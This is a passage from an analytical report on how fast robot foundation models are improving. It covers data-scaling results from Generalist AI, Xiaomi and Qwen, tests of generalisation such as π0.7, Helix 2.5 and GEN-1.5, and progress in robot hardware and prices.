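Generalist AI also tested the models on real robots, in blind comparisons. When each model got only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks themselves, more pretraining data raised the success rate. The best models had all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data, and their success rates reached up to 99% in some cases. This is good evidence that the data helped robots do real tasks. But the company fitted its formula to the error, not to these success rates, so the formula doesn't predict how often a robot will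 succeed at a task such as hanging a shirt.

The post also compares eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers. On tasks that need dexterity, the best dataset gave an error about 4% lower than the worst. If *a* were 0.1, a company would need nearly 60% more data to get the same improvement from volume alone. Generalist AI concludes that quality and variety matter more than volume.

### From action error to finished chores

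*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, published in July 2026, comes closer to what a customer would want to know. Xiaomi's robotics team collected over 100,000 hours of data without robots, by having people do tasks in homes, shops, offices and factories using hand-held grippers fitted with cameras. A separate AI model then labelled the whole collection in about two weeks by describing what changed in each short clip.

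The team lacked the computing power to repeat its training on the full collection, so it tested the effect of data quantity using about 20,000 hours of it. It pretrained separate models on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of those hours, then gave each the same further training on robot data. In the tests, robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The training data included these four tasks but not the rooms or objects used in the tests.

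| Hours of gripper data in pretraining | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26% | 74% |
| about 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| about 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| about 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

The team fitted no formula to these results, but if the floor is zero, the failure rates from 2,500 hours upwards fit an exponent of about 0.3. That matches the easier of the two cases above, in which ten times the data halves the failures. It also matches Holson's impression that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times more data. However, the fit uses only three points, which is very few for a curve, and all three come from the same four chores.

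Xiaomi's results also show why action error, the error in a model's predicted movements, is an unreliable guide to success on real robots. Model size affected action error less than the amount of data did, and the team concluded that data were the main bottleneck. But on real robots, model size mattered about as much as data. Success rose from 61% to 75% to 79% as the model grew from 2.6 to 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters, or about nine percentage points per doubling, compared with about seven for each doubling of the data.

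### Data from different robots

Pooling recordings from every kind of robot could give companies much more data, but different datasets record movement in different ways. One records the angles of seven joints, another records the position of the gripper relative to the robot's base, and a third uses the same robot as the first but measures angles in the opposite direction. A network trained on all of them has to learn that very different numbers can represent the same movement.

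*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (June 2026) tests a solution. The Qwen team put every robot's movements into a common list of 80 numbers, with fixed places for each arm's joints and gripper. It also expressed the gripper's movements as a camera would see them, so that a small movement to the left in the picture has similar numbers for every robot.

The team then trained models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its data, with and without the common form. It tested them on 154 tasks that were absent from all the training sets, across 15 robot types. With the common form, the error fell by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled. Without it, the team strung each robot's numbers together and filled the gaps with zeros, and the error was much higher and changed erratically as the data grew.

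In simulation, the benefit of more pretraining data depended on the test. More data made no clear difference when the scene looked like the examples used for fine-tuning. When the team changed the background, lighting, clutter and table height together, the success rate rose steadily with the amount of pretraining data and reached 50% to 57%.

The common form made a large difference in a trial on real robots. The team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 demonstrations from one two-armed robot and 130 from another. It then tested the second robot on four jobs that the robot's own demonstrations didn't cover, such as stacking blocks and dropping paper balls into a bucket. The robot succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts, compared with five without the camera-based movements and three without the common list. The trial compared data formats, not amounts of data, so it supports the team's explanation but doesn't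 test its scaling curve.

Pooling data also brings in many bad recordings. The team checked whether each robot's commands came before the movements they were supposed to cause. In one part of a public dataset, the team threw out 81% of the recordings because they failed this check.

### Which kinds of variety help

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, kept the amount of data fixed and changed what was in it. They used AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations from a single robot model, and made three datasets that each contained a tenth of it:

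| How they chose the tenth | Average score |
|---|---|
| all the data from a few settings, such as a kitchen counter | 0.33 |
| the tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| a random tenth of the recordings from every task | 0.46 |

The scores are for real robots wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich, with partial credit for each step. The random sample scored higher even though it contained fewer examples of the skills tested. When the researchers added distracting objects or changed the surroundings, variety of settings mattered more than variety of skills.

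Training data doesn't have to come from many kinds of robot. Shi and colleagues compared a model trained only on data from AgiBot's robot with one trained on a public collection covering 22 kinds of robot. After the same fine-tuning, the first model scored 0.43 on a robot that was new to it, and the second scored 0.38 on the same robot. The Qwen result is consistent with this. A company can pool data from many robots if it formats the data carefully, but good data from one robot may work just as well.

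Differences between demonstrators can even hurt performance. If one person moves twice as fast as another, the training data contains different movements for the same scene, with nothing to indicate which the model should copy. Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings to make the speeds more consistent, which raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as they gained from using 2.5 times the pretraining data.

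They also fitted a curve to the gap between the average score and a perfect 1. With *x* demonstrations, the gap is

*y* = 1.24 × *x*^(−0.08).

Halving the gap at that rate takes about 5,800 times as much data. The score was 0.58 with a million demonstrations, so reaching 0.79 would take several billion. But the fit has only four points, and one is a stand-in for a model without pretraining, which has *x* = 0 and can't be included in a power law. Fitting only the other three points gives an exponent of about 0.1, so halving the gap would take about a thousand times as much data.

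That is still far worse than in Xiaomi's test. The two groups used different tasks and scoring, and Xiaomi's data came from a much wider range of places, which should help, according to Shi and colleagues' findings. Nobody has run both datasets through the same test, so the true exponent for household chores could be near either figure or outside the range between them.

### What a few millimetres cost

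Tidying a sofa tolerates an error of a few centimetres, but assembly work often doesn't. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more training data robots need as the required accuracy increases. The researchers worked entirely in simulation, which let them train over 100 models and run tens of thousands of trials. In one task, the robot had to push a square peg into a square hole, with a gap between them that ranged from 10 mm down to 4 mm.

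At each gap, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations *N*, and the exponent fell as the fit got tighter. The researchers then fitted the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate:

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*.

*P* is the gap in millimetres, *m* and *n* are constants, and *c* is the smallest gap the system could reach with unlimited data. As *P* approaches *c*, the fraction grows without limit. For the peg task, *c* was 2.35 mm. The last column below applies this formula to a 90% success rate, with logarithms to base 2 because that reading makes the paper's two sets of fits agree.

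| Gap | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7 times | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | 28 million |

The larger numbers are extrapolations far beyond what anyone trained on, but the pattern is clear enough. A developer can fix the problem with more demonstrations at 10 mm, but that would be impractical at 4 mm.

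Fortunately, *c* depends on the whole system. It rose to 3.85 mm when the researchers removed the camera on the robot's wrist, and fell to 1.27 mm when they changed the demonstrations. The original demonstrations came from a scripted program that paused at the hole and realigned the peg twice, which made it hard for the model to learn when to push. Another program pushed the peg straight in. It failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the researchers kept only its successes, and the model learned better from these. Reducing the variation in the set-up brought *c* down to 1.00 mm.

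Real robots may behave differently. Xu and colleagues trained each model from scratch on a single task, and each point on their curves comes from one training run. A model with broad pretraining might need far fewer demonstrations. They also found a version of Generalist AI's problem with small models. In a task that involved rolling a ball to a target, a small network's success rate was hardly related to the amount of data, while a larger network's followed the power law almost perfectly. They measured success rates because action error did not reliably track them.

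### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots are about 100,000 years of data behind language models. The number makes sense as reading time. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 100,000 years would get through

250 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 100,000 ≈ 13 trillion words,

which is roughly the amount of text that developers use to train a large language model. In hours, 100,000 years is about 877 million. Robot datasets are tiny by comparison, though they have grown quickly. The first two rows below are public datasets that the Qwen team included in its own.

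| Dataset | Hours | Length if played without a break |
|---|---|---|
| DROID (2024), one-armed robots | 500 | 3 weeks |
| AgiBot World (2025), recordings with grippers | 2,400 | 3 months |
| GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 | 31 years |
| Qwen-RobotManip (June 2026) | 38,100 | 4 years |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (July 2026) | over 100,000 | 11 years |

The jump between the second and third rows reflects a change of method as well as more effort, so it shouldn't be extended as a trend. GEN-0's dataset is still more than 3,000 times too small to close the gap. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI would need almost 1,700 years. The first doubling would take six months, the next a year and the one after that two years. If the company could instead double its total every year, it would need about 12 years. It says only that collection is accelerating.

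Robots may not need to close the data gap. An hour of handling objects doesn't provide the same amount of information as an hour of reading, and robot models also get a head start from web data. GEN-0's 31 years of recordings are already more than four times as long as the life of a seven-year-old, who can open an unfamiliar drawer.

Xiaomi's figures give another estimate of how much data robots would need. If its robots' failure rate kept falling with an exponent of 0.3, cutting failures from 25% to 1% would take about 46,000 times the data, or 900 million hours. That is about 100,000 years, which matches the earlier estimate only by coincidence, and an exponent of 0.35 would cut the total to about 200 million hours. Still, the calculation suggests that pretraining alone is a very slow way to reach 99% success. GEN-0 showed that much of the remaining improvement can come from a few hundred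 hours of data on the job itself. This helps a factory that needs a robot for one job more than a household that needs one for hundreds.

### Four ways to get more data

**Hand-held grippers** have made the biggest difference so far. Xiaomi's team collected over 100,000 hours of data with them, compared with about 7,200 hours from its own robots. People can take the grippers anywhere, and nobody has to buy, transport or repair a robot. The model still has to learn to move real robot arms afterwards, and Xiaomi used about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data for that.

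**Video of people at work.** The Qwen team started with 1,933 hours of first-person video in which software had tracked the hands. It treated the midpoint between the thumb and fingertips as the position of an imaginary gripper. Then it replaced the person's arms in the picture with a robot's and slowed the video down, because people move faster than robots. By repeating this for 15 kinds of robot, the team turned 1,933 hours into 24,808, nearly two thirds of its dataset. The same human movements appear with up to 15 different robots, so the converted video contains less than 24,808 hours of new experience. In the hardest simulated test, adding raw video to the robot data barely changed the success rate (from 54.7% to 55.0%), while adding the converted video raised it to 58.7%. The gain is modest, but this kind of data is potentially very plentiful.

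A simulated robot can practise faster than real time without breaking anything. Over 3,600 hours of the Qwen team's data came from simulations. But the usefulness of simulated data depends on how accurately the simulator models physics, and friction, squashy food and crumpled cloth, which make household work difficult, are hard to model accurately.

A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 73 million hours a year, enough to close the 100,000-year gap in 12 years. It would also record real mistakes, which demonstrations often leave out. But companies first need robots good enough that customers would keep 10,000 of them busy. Early customers also want robots for narrow jobs. The work of Shi and colleagues suggests that a model would learn much less from folding another million towels in the same laundries than from spending the same number of hours in different places.

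Generalist AI announced in its post that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Eight months later, Xiaomi's team, with more than a third as many hours of data, called data the primary bottleneck. Both companies had an interest in their claims, since Generalist AI was advertising its dataset and Xiaomi was explaining why it had built one. Xiaomi's claim has better support, because its robots were still improving at the largest amount of data tested.

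### How much computing robots use

Few robot developers publish enough to work out how much computing they used for training. One that does is the Chinese company Astribot. *Mind to Hand* (2025) describes how it took a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on about 407 billion tokens, the small pieces into which models divide text, images and movements. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the parameters times the tokens:

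6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4.07 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²².

This total leaves out the training of the original vision-language model, and many of the tokens it counts were pictures and text with no robot in them. By the same rule, a language model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 13 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens, would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 400 times Astribot's total. Astribot's total is also about a sixtieth of the 10²⁴ operations in Cotra's lifetime anchor, her estimate of the computation a human brain does while growing up.

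So robot developers could use far more computing without going beyond what language-model developers already do, if they had enough data to justify it. At present, their data would run out quickly. Generalist AI says its system can process 6.85 years of recordings in a day, so it could go through all 270,000 hours in less than five days. At the same speed, 100,000 years of recordings would take 40 years.

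## How quickly are robots learning to handle tasks they were not trained on?

Robots could improve much sooner than the growth of their training data suggests if they could do chores that are not in that data. Since 2025, several companies have reported that their robots can do new chores, but they often mean different things by "new", and most of the successes are with familiar chores in unfamiliar places.

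### Why robots might not have to learn every chore separately

Optimists point first to what robots can learn from data collected outside robotics. Many developers build on a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web what an air fryer looks like and what people put in it. They then need robot data mainly to teach movement.

Robots might also combine skills they learned separately. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which announced a robot model of that name, compares this to language models. A language model that can translate English into French and write in JSON, a data format, can produce a French translation in JSON. A robot that had learned 50 actions and 200 objects separately, and could combine them freely, would have learned 250 things but could attempt up to 10,000 pairs. Each further action would add up to 200 more. On this view, the range of tasks grows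 much faster than the training data.

Physical skills don't combine that neatly. Many of the 10,000 pairs make no sense, and wiping headphones takes a lighter touch than wiping a counter.

The argument also relies on copying skills between models and robots. Physical Intelligence had used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for jobs such as folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It then added recordings of the specialists at work to the training data for π0.7. That single model matched the specialists' success rates, and any robot that runs it gets all those skills.

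Pooling experience this way brings in clumsy attempts and failures, which could teach the model bad habits. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the model, describes how the researchers labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, one with labels and one without for each of four sets of recordings: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80%, and all of them. Adding lower-quality recordings still improved the models trained with labels, but could make those trained without labels worse.

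A test of generalisation covers only what the developers kept out of the training data. A robot that can clear dishes in any kitchen may still be unable to use a toaster in its own laboratory, so success in new places is weak evidence that a robot can do new tasks.

### New homes and new objects

π0.5, from April 2025, was a test of new places. Black and colleagues wrote that their goal was not to teach the robot new skills or make it especially dexterous. They varied the number of locations in the training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of examples the same. They then tested the models in mock homes that were absent from the data, on putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry away, and on making a bed.

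Scores generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes themselves. For chores like these, about a hundred homes were enough to remove most of the disadvantage of working somewhere new. That small number is probably the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to sell household robots. But the comparison only measures how much an unfamiliar home lowers the robot's scores, and the robot could still be far from perfect in a familiar one.

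The result also depended on the rest of the training data. Black and colleagues found that a model with the same 104 locations but none of the other sources did much worse. They measured what each source contributed by leaving it out and asking the robot to put named objects away:

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 83% | 94% |
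| without web pictures and text | 82% | 74% |
| without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| without stationary arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Removing the web data made almost no difference with familiar kinds of object but lowered the score by 20 percentage points with unfamiliar kinds. This is direct evidence that a model can apply concepts from the web to physical work. Data from other robots mattered even more for both kinds of object. Oddly, the full model scored higher with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, but this may only mean that the unfamiliar ones were easier to pick up.

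In the final test, the team ran ten trials of each task in each of three real homes and gave partial credit for unfinished work. On 17 September 2026, the humanoid maker Figure published a larger and stricter test, in which its new model, Helix 2.5, controlled humanoids in 30 homes around San Francisco. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. Figure had collected no data in any of the homes, and it set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began. It fixed the scoring rules in advance and used one unchanged version of the model for each chore. The robot got no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

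The robots succeeded in 56% of 420 trials, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*. They succeeded 67% of the time at making beds, 62% at folding towels and 40% at tidying toys.

The strict scoring makes these numbers look worse next to π0.5's than they are. To pass the toy test, a robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. A robot with an independent 94% chance of putting away each toy would pass a 14-toy test only about 42% of the time, but it would score about 94% with partial credit.

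Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure had already trained the Helix 2.5 robots elsewhere on each chore, including making a bed. Only the places and objects were new. This was still an advance on Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which depended on data from the places where it would work.

Figure attributes the advance to Index, its collection of more than 16 million videos of human behaviour. The company compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and the same training on the three chores but no pretraining on Index. Blind graders passed only 9% of that model's attempts. The comparison shows that pretraining on human behaviour is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than starting from a vision-language model, as Helix 02 did and most developers do.

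### A sweet potato in an air fryer

In April 2026, a year after π0.5, Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.7 model had pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped a pair of headphones. The company had not deliberately collected training data for any of these tasks.

Longer tasks were harder. A robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and did part of the job, but never finished. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The company then used these instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, without anyone having to teleoperate the robot through the task. After that, the robot did the task about as well on its own as it had with coaching.

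The robot can also get its instructions as pictures. A separate model, called a world model, generates a picture of what the robot's cameras should see at the end of the next step, and π0.7 moves to bring the real scene closer to that picture. In one test, the training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way. When given a written instruction to do the reverse, earlier models tended to repeat the movement from the training data. Ai and colleagues found that the pictures were critical to getting the food back into the fridge.

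It is hard to know how new these tasks were. After a lot of searching, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of its robots closing an air fryer in a home, plus some related material in a public dataset. The closest recordings looked quite different from what the robot did, which supports the claim that it was combining skills. But Ai and colleagues admit that the training data is too large for them to tell definitively which tasks it includes. They add that they use "generalisation" to mean mixing familiar pieces.

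Where a robot picked up a skill matters for forecasting, because a robot that depends on loosely similar recordings will have more trouble with chores that people rarely record. In an experiment that supports this concern, Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks and retrained the model, which then did much worse on several new short tasks. Removing a random fifth did far less harm. A robot's ability to recombine what it has learned therefore seems to come from varied data, which someone has to collect.

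π0.7 was also less reliable outside its training data. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot.

### Laundry with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry folding with a pair of small, light arms. It then tried the same task on two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. It had no recordings of these arms folding laundry, but the robot folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time.

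π0.7 used different movements on the larger robot instead of replaying the smaller robot's. People controlling the smaller robot's light arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 lowered the industrial arm's gripper straight down, which suited the larger arms better. In another test, the small robot had used one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put shirts inside, but a single UR5e arm could reach over the bag and drop them in.

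The model's training data included UR5e arms doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, though they were among the rarest robots in it. So the test was of a new combination of robot and task. The shirts also started flat on the table, which is easier than having to pull them out of a basket.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators controlled the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with this robot and got no practice beforehand. Each made three attempts, and together they succeeded 80.6% of the time. That figure doesn't fit 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be more than ten points higher or lower. The model did roughly as well as an expert using awkward equipment for the first time, which is impressive but well short of a person folding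 a shirt by hand.

If transferring skills between different robots becomes dependable, companies could record skills on cheap, light arms and use them on expensive industrial ones. Existing robot data would also become more useful, because every new robot design could start with skills from the old ones.

### An hour of practice

Generalist separated skills from bodies more completely. Its GEN-1 model, also from April 2026, trained on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people, with no robot data at all. When the company then gave it about an hour of data from a robot doing a job, the model had to learn the robot and the job together. Generalist published success rates for three jobs:

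| Job | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company's advertised averages of 19%, 64% and 99% come from these three rows. The company also acknowledged that GEN-1 could not reach 99% on some of the jobs it had tried.

The robots practised every job, so these results don't show success at untrained tasks. But they needed only about an hour of data per job, little enough that a factory could retrain a robot whenever its products changed. The improvement over GEN-0 came from several things at once, as Generalist had nearly doubled its data, changed its algorithms, and added reinforcement learning and human guidance.

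Generalist also filmed long runs without human help, including 200 boxes and 100 phones in a row. If a robot folded each box correctly with probability 98.5%, and the attempts were independent, its chance of folding 200 in a row would be

0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The run is therefore good evidence of a success rate above 98.5%, unless the company filmed many runs and chose the best.

Generalist says it has since used GEN-1 with a broad range of robot hands. This matters because different workplaces need different grippers, and collecting separate data for each would be expensive.

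### A single demonstration

By August 2026, the practice needed to learn a short task had fallen to a few seconds. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can copy a short task after one demonstration, without further training. This is in-context learning, which language models also do. For example, a chatbot given a question and answer about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* will usually answer a question about *War and Peace* in the same form.

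GEN-1.5 takes in a 30-second window of video, sensor readings and movements, and outputs 100 movement commands a second. During pretraining, it learned to predict what came next in recordings of people at work. To teach it a task, an operator places a recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the window. The rest of the window holds what the robot has recently sensed and done. The model then continues the sequence. If this works, the robot performs the demonstrated task with movements that fit where the objects are now.

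The difference from fine-tuning is in where the demonstration goes. If *d* is the demonstration, *o* is what the robot senses, *a* is its next movement and *θ* stands for the model's weights, then fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the weights,

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*; *d*),

and the robot acts on P(*a* | *o*) with the new weights *θ*′. Here *L* is the model's error on the demonstration, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. In-context learning keeps *θ* as it is and uses P(*a* | *d*, *o*), so the demonstration is just more input. An operator can swap it for another at once, but the robot no longer has it to copy when it leaves the window.

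Generalist did not train the model to do this and isn't sure why the model can. It suggests one possible reason is that physical work often repeats. Somebody packing boxes makes nearly the same movements every few seconds, so a model that predicts recordings of such work well may learn to spot a pattern and continue it.

Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars, undoing zips and taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration. It succeeded 83% of the time after ten small adjustments to its weights, using five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations). Those adjustments changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so the model must already have learned most of what the tasks required.

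It is doubtful that the tasks were new in the strictest sense. Generalist says it did not deliberately include them in the pretraining data, which is a weaker claim than saying they were absent. Its recordings come from homes, warehouses and factories, where people routinely open jars and zips. The company describes this sort of teaching as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

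Some of the model's improvisations are harder to explain that way. After five minutes of examples in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush, a robot used a banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes and found nothing closely similar. But these are selected examples without a success rate, so they don't show how often the robot can improvise like this.

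A 30-second window is too short for a demonstration of cooking a meal. An operator can fit two short demonstrations in it, such as unzipping a pouch and taking out the money, and the robot will do one after the other. For much longer tasks, the model would need a bigger window or another part of the system to supply demonstrations as the robot works.

Skild AI claims to have overcome this limit with S1, a model it announced on 25 August 2026. The company says a robot can do a task after watching one video of a person doing it, even if the task takes ten minutes and was not in the pretraining data. The user simply adds the video to the model's prompt, according to chief executive Deepak Pathak, quoted in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026).

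*Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that S1 succeeded on 66% of attempts at unseen tasks, against 9% for a similar model given written instructions. If the figures hold up, they suggest that people should show robots what to do instead of telling them. Generalist makes the same point using Lego bricks, since pressing them together is much easier than describing how to do it. S1's result would also be the strongest on new tasks so far, since ten minutes is long enough for many real chores. However, Skild released neither a paper nor the model, so outsiders cannot check what "unseen" meant.

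### How much of this outsiders can check

The companies that built these systems also ran the tests, and their announcements don't include independent replications. The tests differed in what was new to the robots, and some companies disclosed more than others about the number of attempts.

| System | What was new | What the training included | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | homes and objects | similar chores in about 100 other homes | 10 per task in each real home |
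| Helix 2.5 | homes and objects | the same three chores elsewhere | 420 |
| π0.7, air fryer | task | a few recordings of similar appliances | results given as percentages |
| π0.7, T-shirts | pairing of robot and task | laundry on other robots, other tasks on this one | 30 by human operators, for comparison |
| GEN-1 | robot, before the hour of practice | about an hour of robot data on each job | runs of up to 1,800 without help |
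| GEN-1.5 | task, at least in part | wide-ranging recordings of people at work | ten tasks, attempts per task not given |
| S1 | task, according to Skild | not public | not public |

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that Figure's results have not been independently peer-reviewed, and Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that Generalist offered no outside validation. Figure's is still the most convincing test of robots in new places, because the company fixed the rules beforehand and counted every unfinished job as a failure. The evidence on new tasks is weaker because fewer details have been published and nobody can be sure what the training data contained.

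A forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from scores of 94% on objects in drawers, 56% on whole chores and 59% on jars and zips, because each company chose its own tasks and scoring, and no single test covers all the results. Sixteen months separate a robot that could do familiar chores in a new home from one that could copy a short task after a single demonstration. That looks like rapid progress, but even the apparent order depends partly on when each company published, since Figure's test of new homes came after Generalist's test of new tasks.

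The results do have moderate success rates in common. Helix 2.5, GEN-1.5 and S1 succeeded between 56% and 66% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, and π0.7 between 60% and 80%. The robots that reached 99% had all practised the job.

### Whether movement is like language

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the roboticist Jonathan Hurst doubt that the methods behind language models will carry over to movement. LeCun argues that a language model can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is limited. But nobody can list all the ways a dropped towel might land, and most of the differences don't matter. He thinks robots need to plan with models that predict the consequences of an action but leave out the unpredictable details.

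Text also leaves out physical details, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Developers partly accept both points in how they build their models. Generalist trains from scratch on recordings of physical activity. Figure did the same with Helix 2.5, after starting its previous model from a vision-language model. Both companies still follow language model developers in pretraining one large network on a huge and varied dataset, which they say produces the improvement. The scores of GEN-1 and Helix 2.5 against models without pretraining support this claim.

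Physical Intelligence still starts from a vision-language model, and the 20 points that web data added for unfamiliar objects support that choice. The company has also moved some way towards LeCun's position, since π0.7 uses predictions of what the scene should look like next. But its world model generates complete images, while LeCun would leave out most of the detail.

These results are evidence against the strong claim that nothing from language models carries over to robots. They are weaker evidence about whether the same methods will produce dependable robots. A language model's first draft can be useful even if it is wrong a third of the time, because checking it usually takes little effort, but if a robot fails to make a third of the beds, a person still has to make them.

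General language models may be more useful for planning than for movement. They can choose the next step from a list of skills the robot already has, or write a short program that uses those skills. Researchers were trying both by 2023. In the air fryer experiment, the robot couldn't finish on its own but did much better when a person supplied the steps, so part of the difficulty was planning. Better language models could reduce that part without new robot data. They would not help a robot that interpreted the instruction to open the basket correctly but couldn't grip the handle.

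### Five minutes for every box

Companies that need robots to work dependably still train them for the specific task. Galbot's pharmacy robot repeats the same basic movement all day but needs five minutes of training for each new product. Generalist also needed five minutes of data to get GEN-1.5 to 83% on a new short task.

Five minutes of training per product is not much time for a warehouse. One with 5,000 products would need about 420 hours to cover them all, and could spread the work out as new products arrived. Relying on a single demonstration per product would save most of that time, but at GEN-1.5's 59% success rate, staff would have to deal with about two boxes in every five.

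The same five minutes would be a much bigger nuisance at home. A warehouse may train the robot once and then handle thousands of identical boxes, while a family might buy one jar of an unfamiliar brand and never buy it again.

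## How fast are robot bodies, hands and prices improving?

Better training can't stop a motor from overheating or a cable from working loose. A robot's parts are improving at very different rates. The fastest humanoids more than doubled their sprinting speed in a year, while robot hands still have only a crude sense of touch. Prices have also dropped sharply, but cheaper manufacturing explains much less of the drop than you might think from the headline figures.

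### From 20 seconds to under nine

The winning 100-metre time at the Beijing robot games fell from over 20 seconds in 2025 to 8.86 in 2026, so the winner's average speed rose from less than 5 metres a second to 11.3. No recorded measure of robot hands improved that much in a year.

Sprinting is an unusually convenient problem for engineers because it has a single measure of success and the track is flat, hard and the same at every step. A simulator can therefore predict quite accurately what will happen when a foot lands, and a simulated robot can practise the same stride thousands of times without anyone building or repairing anything. The race also ends before the motors heat up much, and the robot doesn't need working hands.

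Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the weakness of this method the "blind gymnast" problem, according to the Hindustan Times. The robot performs a practised routine as if blindfolded, so an unexpected kerb or small child can bring it down. Developers can add random kerbs to the simulation, but it is much harder to simulate everything that might happen to a wet plate or a crumpled shirt. Using sprint times to predict progress in housework would therefore mean extrapolating from the part of robotics where simulation works best.

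### Motors, gears and hands

Motors have improved partly because other industries paid to develop them. Ritesh Ragavender, who runs the Brooklyn robot company Reflex, told the Hindustan Times that consumer drones had created a market for smaller, stronger and more efficient motors, which robot makers can adapt for arms and fingers. Electric cars created a similar market for better batteries.

A small motor spins fast but with little force, so each joint also needs gears that trade speed for force. In a walking robot, these gears take a shock at every step. According to its 2026 share prospectus, Unitree builds the motor, gears, electronics, sensors and cooling into a single housing and shapes the gear teeth to withstand impacts. A more flexible gearbox, meant to absorb harder impacts, was still in trial production. Unitree claims that its motors beat the industry average for force and power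 relative to their size, but this doesn't show how fast motors are improving.

The comparison of whole robot bodies over the longest period comes from Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University. One of his first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and he says an equivalent from a big Chinese maker now costs about $50,000 and is better built. If the price fell steadily, it halved about every four and a half years. That is fast for machinery, but computing prices fell much faster in the trend Moravec relied on.

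The best robot hands now match or exceed human hands in the movements their fingers can make, but they can't feel nearly as much. Righetti points out that a person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or notice a small difference in temperature between two objects. *Humanoid Robots* (2026), a brief from the consultancy Bain, reports that for the robot as a whole, intelligence and perception are advancing quickly, while power systems and sensor density remain substantial bottlenecks.

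### Does fine work need a sense of touch?

Brooks thinks a popular plan for training humanoids, showing them large amounts of video of people at work, will fail because video doesn't capture touch. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, names Tesla and Figure among the companies following this plan. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip.

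To show how much people depend on these receptors, Brooks describes an experiment from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson. A person who could easily pick up and light a match fumbled and took several times as long after an anaesthetic numbed their fingertips, even though they could still see the match and move every finger.

Brooks also notes that neural networks succeeded with speech, pictures and text after researchers had spent decades learning how to capture that data and present it in a useful form. Touch has no comparable tradition, so he doubts that collecting more video will make up for that.

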